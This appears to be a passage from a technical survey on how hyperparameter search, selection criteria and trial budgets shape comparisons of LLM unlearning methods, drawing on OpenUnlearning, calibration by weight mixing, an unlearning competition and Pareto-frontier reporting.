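Raj's limits on accuracy loss protected only the abilities that the chosen benchmarks tested. Every grid search has the same weakness, because its result depends on what the score measures and on the data used to compute it. Researchers still need theory to choose the score, even though they can try every combination without it.

### Two criteria applied to one grid

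Suppose a developer runs an unlearning method with two learning rates and two retain weights, and measures three things on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting is high when the model can't reproduce the forget-set answers. Resemblance is high when the model treats the forget set as a model that never saw it would. Utility has its usual meaning. The developer combines these scores with a harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which is low if any one score is low. The results are made up:

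| Learning rate | α | Forgetting | Resemblance | Utility | Mean of forgetting and utility | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.52 | **0.59** |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.80 | **0.87** | 0.03 |

A developer who uses only two of the scores picks the strongest intervention, but adding the third changes the choice to the weakest. Someone who wants the most forgetting with utility of at least 0.95 would pick the second row. A finer grid would not settle which setting is best, because the criteria define a good result differently.

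### How OpenUnlearning tunes and ranks methods

The same conflict appears with real methods in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for running unlearning methods and benchmarks under the same conditions. The researchers used it to compare eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They allowed 27 tuning trials per method, although the grids they list contain 20 to 27 settings.

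Dorna and colleagues base their final ranking of methods on the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility scores. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data. It is high when the attacks give similar results on the unlearned model and on a model retrained without the forget set. A developer who needs unlearning normally doesn't have that retrained model, so they chose each method's setting by forgetting and utility alone.

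They then ranked the chosen models twice, once with privacy included in the score and once without it. The table shows six of the eight methods. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, adjusted to make the forget-set tokens less likely, and AltPO trains it to prefer plausible alternative answers.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without |
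|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. The method makes the correct answers far less likely than they would be under a model that was never trained on them. This improves its forgetting score, but an attacker can notice the unusually low probabilities.

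The last row shows how badly the two-part score can mislead. The retrained model is the ideal outcome of unlearning, yet its forgetting and utility scores give a harmonic mean of only 0.47, below six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58 in both rankings, but that figure includes privacy.)

The ranking with privacy isn't entirely fair to gradient difference either. Dorna and colleagues picked its setting with a criterion that rewards extreme forgetting, as in the bottom row of the made-up grid, then judged the result with a score that penalizes extreme forgetting. A gentler setting from the same grid might have scored much better. They acknowledge that how a setting is selected can significantly affect rankings, and they leave open which procedure is best.

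### Which scores a developer may use

Machine learning researchers normally avoid tuning on test data. Dorna and colleagues argue that TOFU and MUSE are different because the developer has to remove a known set of texts, so checking those texts repeatedly is part of the task. They rule out tuning on scores that need a retrained model or unseen data from exactly the same source, since a developer would have neither.

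The first argument is convincing for a fixed list of texts but weaker for a subject such as hazardous biology, where the test questions are only a sample of what the model should forget. The second is realistic, but following it means giving up the scores that would reveal excessive forgetting. The researchers suggest stopping once the model has returned to its "default" behaviour on the forget set, but it is hard to know what that behaviour is without a retrained model.

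They also tested how well different metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts and 30 without them, then calculated how often each metric ranked a model from the first group above one from the second. The truth ratio, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, ranked them correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the plain probability of the answer and 79 percent for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

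These errors matter more in a search than in a single evaluation, because a search over 27 settings may pick the setting whose forgetting the metric overstates most. Most of the membership attacks separated the two groups well, but their scores often changed when the researchers compressed the unlearned models to 4-bit precision, even though compression adds no knowledge.

### Mixing weights to equalize utility

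Comparisons are also difficult when one method forgets more and another preserves more utility. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) brings every method to about the same utility and then compares only forgetting. It measures both with extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right has an extraction strength of 0.7.

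To adjust utility, they mix the weights from before and after unlearning, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$:

$$\theta_\mu = (1-\mu)\,\theta_0 + \mu\,\theta_u = \theta_0 + \mu\,(\theta_u - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1$$

In a step it calls calibration, the paper searches for the largest mixing factor μ (written α in the paper) at which extraction strength on the data the model should retain stays above a chosen share of its original value.

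The second form of the equation shows that mixing keeps a fraction μ of the change from unlearning. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.60, mixing with μ = 0.25 sets it to 0.75. Calibration therefore adjusts strength after training. It can't change the intervention site, because it shrinks the change to every weight by the same factor. Lee and colleagues used the same mixing to draw their curves of retention against forgetting.

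Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to retuning because it works with any method and needs no new training run. In their tests with four methods on two models, extraction strength changed smoothly with μ, while small changes in hyperparameters often changed the results abruptly.

The next table shows extraction strength after calibration for Llama-2-7B on TOFU forget sets of three sizes. Lower is better. The KL method combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's predictions on other data close to the original ones.

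| Method | 1% of authors | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Without calibration, gradient ascent lowers extraction strength to nearly zero on both the forget set and everything else. Calibration restores most of the other knowledge, but also much of the forget set. In later tests by the same first author, uncalibrated RMU also removed most of what the model should have kept. With calibration and 5 percent of the authors to forget, RMU's extraction strength is still 0.40 on the forget set, compared with 0.71 on the rest.

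Gradient difference and KL, both older and simpler than NPO, perform well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to tuning the weight on the term that protects other knowledge. But the ranking changes with the task: gradient ascent beats NPO when the model has to forget 1 percent of the authors and does far worse at 5 percent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) similarly reports that unlearning results vary across tasks, so the best setting or method on one benchmark may not be the best on another.

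The calibration is also too loose for its purpose. At 10 percent, extraction strength on the data to keep was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.79 for RMU, or 85 and 95 percent of the original value. RMU lost less utility, which makes its forgetting look worse by comparison.

Dorna and colleagues object that the method relies on extraction strength alone. Nobody has shown that this metric covers every aspect of forgetting, and it doesn't account for the privacy risk of forgetting too much. The method also doesn't check whether answers about the forget set are still fluent, and it leaves open whether the same score may be used both to choose a model and to rank it. Dorna and colleagues concede that their own benchmark has the same limitations to a smaller degree.

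Because μ is between 0 and 1, mixing can weaken an intervention but not strengthen it. A method run too gently will look poor at any μ, so calibration doesn't remove the need to search for settings that are strong enough.

### Developing a method against the final score

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, analyse a competition in which 1,121 teams optimized one published score. The teams wrote algorithms to make an image classifier, trained to guess people's ages, forget some of the people in its training data. The score was

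$$\text{final score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy}}{\text{retain accuracy after retraining}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy}}{\text{test accuracy after retraining}}$$

The first factor, $\mathcal{F}$, is high when the outputs of 512 unlearned models on the forget set are hard to tell apart from those of 512 retrained models, so forgetting too much or too little lowers it. Because the factors are multiplied, a method that loses a tenth of each accuracy scores 81 percent of its $\mathcal{F}$. The entry with the best $\mathcal{F}$ set 99 percent of the weights to zero, and its score was reduced the most by lost accuracy.

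Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organizers kept secret the images and the details of the attacks used to compute $\mathcal{F}$, so that nobody could tailor an algorithm to them. They also computed the final standings on a new random split into forget and retain sets, because a team might have overfitted to the first one.

Several of the leading entries beat five established methods. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the teams had improved their entries against this score, while the established methods may have been designed for other scores. A fair comparison requires tuning the established methods for the same score. Otherwise, part of the gap will come from differences in what the methods were designed to optimize.

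The researchers tested how well settings transfer by running the algorithms on a dataset of handwritten characters. They first kept the settings tuned on the face images, then tried three values for each of three hyperparameters. In both tests, some of the leading entries fell behind established methods. The entry that removed 99 percent of the weights did best by far with unchanged settings. The researchers caution that extensive tuning could change the ranking again, so the test measures how easily someone can reuse a method rather than its best possible performance.

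Unlike OpenUnlearning's tuning score, this score penalizes excessive forgetting, but computing it requires hundreds of retrained models. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, evaluation that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning.

### One configuration for every method

Some benchmarks avoid tuning by running every method with the same settings. This can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one loss can be far too low for another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which take images as well as text. The models had to forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Methods scored well if the model still answered questions about the concepts to keep but not about the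 ones to forget.

With a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA, RMU clearly beat the KL method, which seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the KL method beat RMU by a wide margin. When the researchers searched separately for each method, they selected 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both, and the KL method finished third and RMU fifth. A benchmark that fixed the rate at 10⁻⁵ would have reversed the order of the two methods.

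On LLaVA, the selected rates differed between methods by up to a factor of 200, from 10⁻⁶ for gradient ascent to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for training the model to answer "I don't know". In one test on Qwen, the "I don't know" method worked only at the highest of its four candidate rates and had almost no effect at the other three.

Chew and colleagues found that five of eight earlier benchmarks for such models used one configuration for all methods. On one of these benchmarks, a pruning method called MANU beat gradient difference. In the new comparison, gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while MANU ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. Tuning explains only part of this reversal, because the new benchmark also uses different concepts and tests the models on new images.

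A separate search can also misjudge a method if its range is too narrow. On Qwen, the KL method ranked seventh and left the model almost unchanged. Its selected learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, was the highest in its grid, which did not include the rate that had worked on LLaVA. The search on Qwen selected the highest available rate for six of the eight methods with a learning rate to tune. Higher rates might have improved some of them and changed the ranking again.

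### Equal trial budgets

Giving every method the same number of runs prevents researchers from tuning their own method more carefully than the others. OpenUnlearning's grids add up to 199 runs for eight methods. Dorna and colleagues give a time of about 15 minutes per run for their 1-billion-parameter model, so the whole comparison would take about 50 hours on one GPU. Larger models make each run slower and more expensive.

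Even when every method gets the same number of trials, those trials can be more useful for some methods than for others. For RMU, the researchers tried three layers, three steering coefficients and three learning rates, but they did not vary the retain weight, although earlier searches had selected values from 5 to 1,000. RMU had the lowest utility of the eight methods, and a larger retain weight might have raised it. For gradient difference, they used 20 trials to vary only the learning rate and the retain weight. A method with more settings needs more trials for the same coverage, so giving every method the same number favours methods with fewer settings. This is arguably fair, because users have to run the search too.

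### Separate data for tuning

Ashuach et al. and LACUNA both chose settings on one set of questions and reported results on another, so a setting that scored well by chance on the first set would not inflate the reported results.

Splitting a benchmark makes its scores less precise. For accuracy near the guessing rate, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points on half of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, compared with 1.2 on the full set. Some datasets are too small to split. Chew and colleagues had five training images per concept and ten for testing, so they selected settings on the same five images used for unlearning. This kept the test images out of the search, but it favours settings that make the model forget particular pictures instead of the concept. In one example they show, the model does worse on the forget-set images it was trained on than on new images of the same concepts.

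Separate data also can't repair a bad criterion. If the score rewards excessive forgetting, it will do so on new questions as well.

### Reporting the whole frontier

Another remedy is to report the whole Pareto frontier instead of choosing one setting. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) did this for seven methods in *Forget What Comes Next*, partly because they considered selection criteria unreliable. One of the seven was their own method, PINT, which trains the model so that its representations of forget-set text contain as little information as possible about the next token.

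They summarize each frontier by the area under it. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, which is either a retrained model or a known value such as the guessing rate. Utility is a fraction of the original model's. Suppose one setting gets halfway to the target with no loss of utility, another gets 80 percent of the way and keeps 90 percent of utility, and a third reaches the target but keeps only 60 percent. The area is

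$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.89$$

Forgetting beyond the target doesn't raise the score, so the measure doesn't favor extreme settings as OpenUnlearning's two-part score does. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of the six other methods averaged 0.90.

A frontier can also show whether a poor result comes from the method or from the setting. In one test, a model learned the occupations and university majors of invented people and then had to forget only the occupations. After RMU, accuracy on the majors fell from 99 to 19 percent, while PINT kept it at 97 percent. Tuning RMU over layers and hyperparameters did not close the gap, which is much stronger evidence against RMU on this task than one failed run.

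The search covered about 2,400 settings and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 50 minutes per setting. Few groups can run a search this large for each new paper, and larger models need even more compute. The researchers also tested PINT on a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not plot frontiers for the other methods at that size.

Even this large search fixed RMU at layer 7 on most benchmarks and included three other layers only on TOFU. PINT's loss doesn't require choosing a layer, but on WMDP the researchers still limited its weight changes to layers 5 to 7, following RMU. Adding settings can raise a frontier but never lower it, so methods that get more trials have an advantage. Noisier results also give a method an advantage, because the frontier keeps its luckiest runs. Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method exactly nine runs on one benchmark, but on most of the others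 they extended each method's ranges until the results covered the whole trade-off.

Researchers who report a frontier still have to choose what to measure. When the researchers tested forgetting of news articles with questions about their content, no method reached the retrained model's level while keeping more than two thirds of the original utility. When they tested whether the model could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91 percent of utility and gradient ascent with 83 percent. On TOFU, NPO and UNDIAL scored above the original model because they train on retain-set answers that are also part of the utility test. The researchers therefore capped utility at 100 percent, but such training can still hide damage elsewhere. Developers who want to release a model also need a criterion for picking one point on the frontier.
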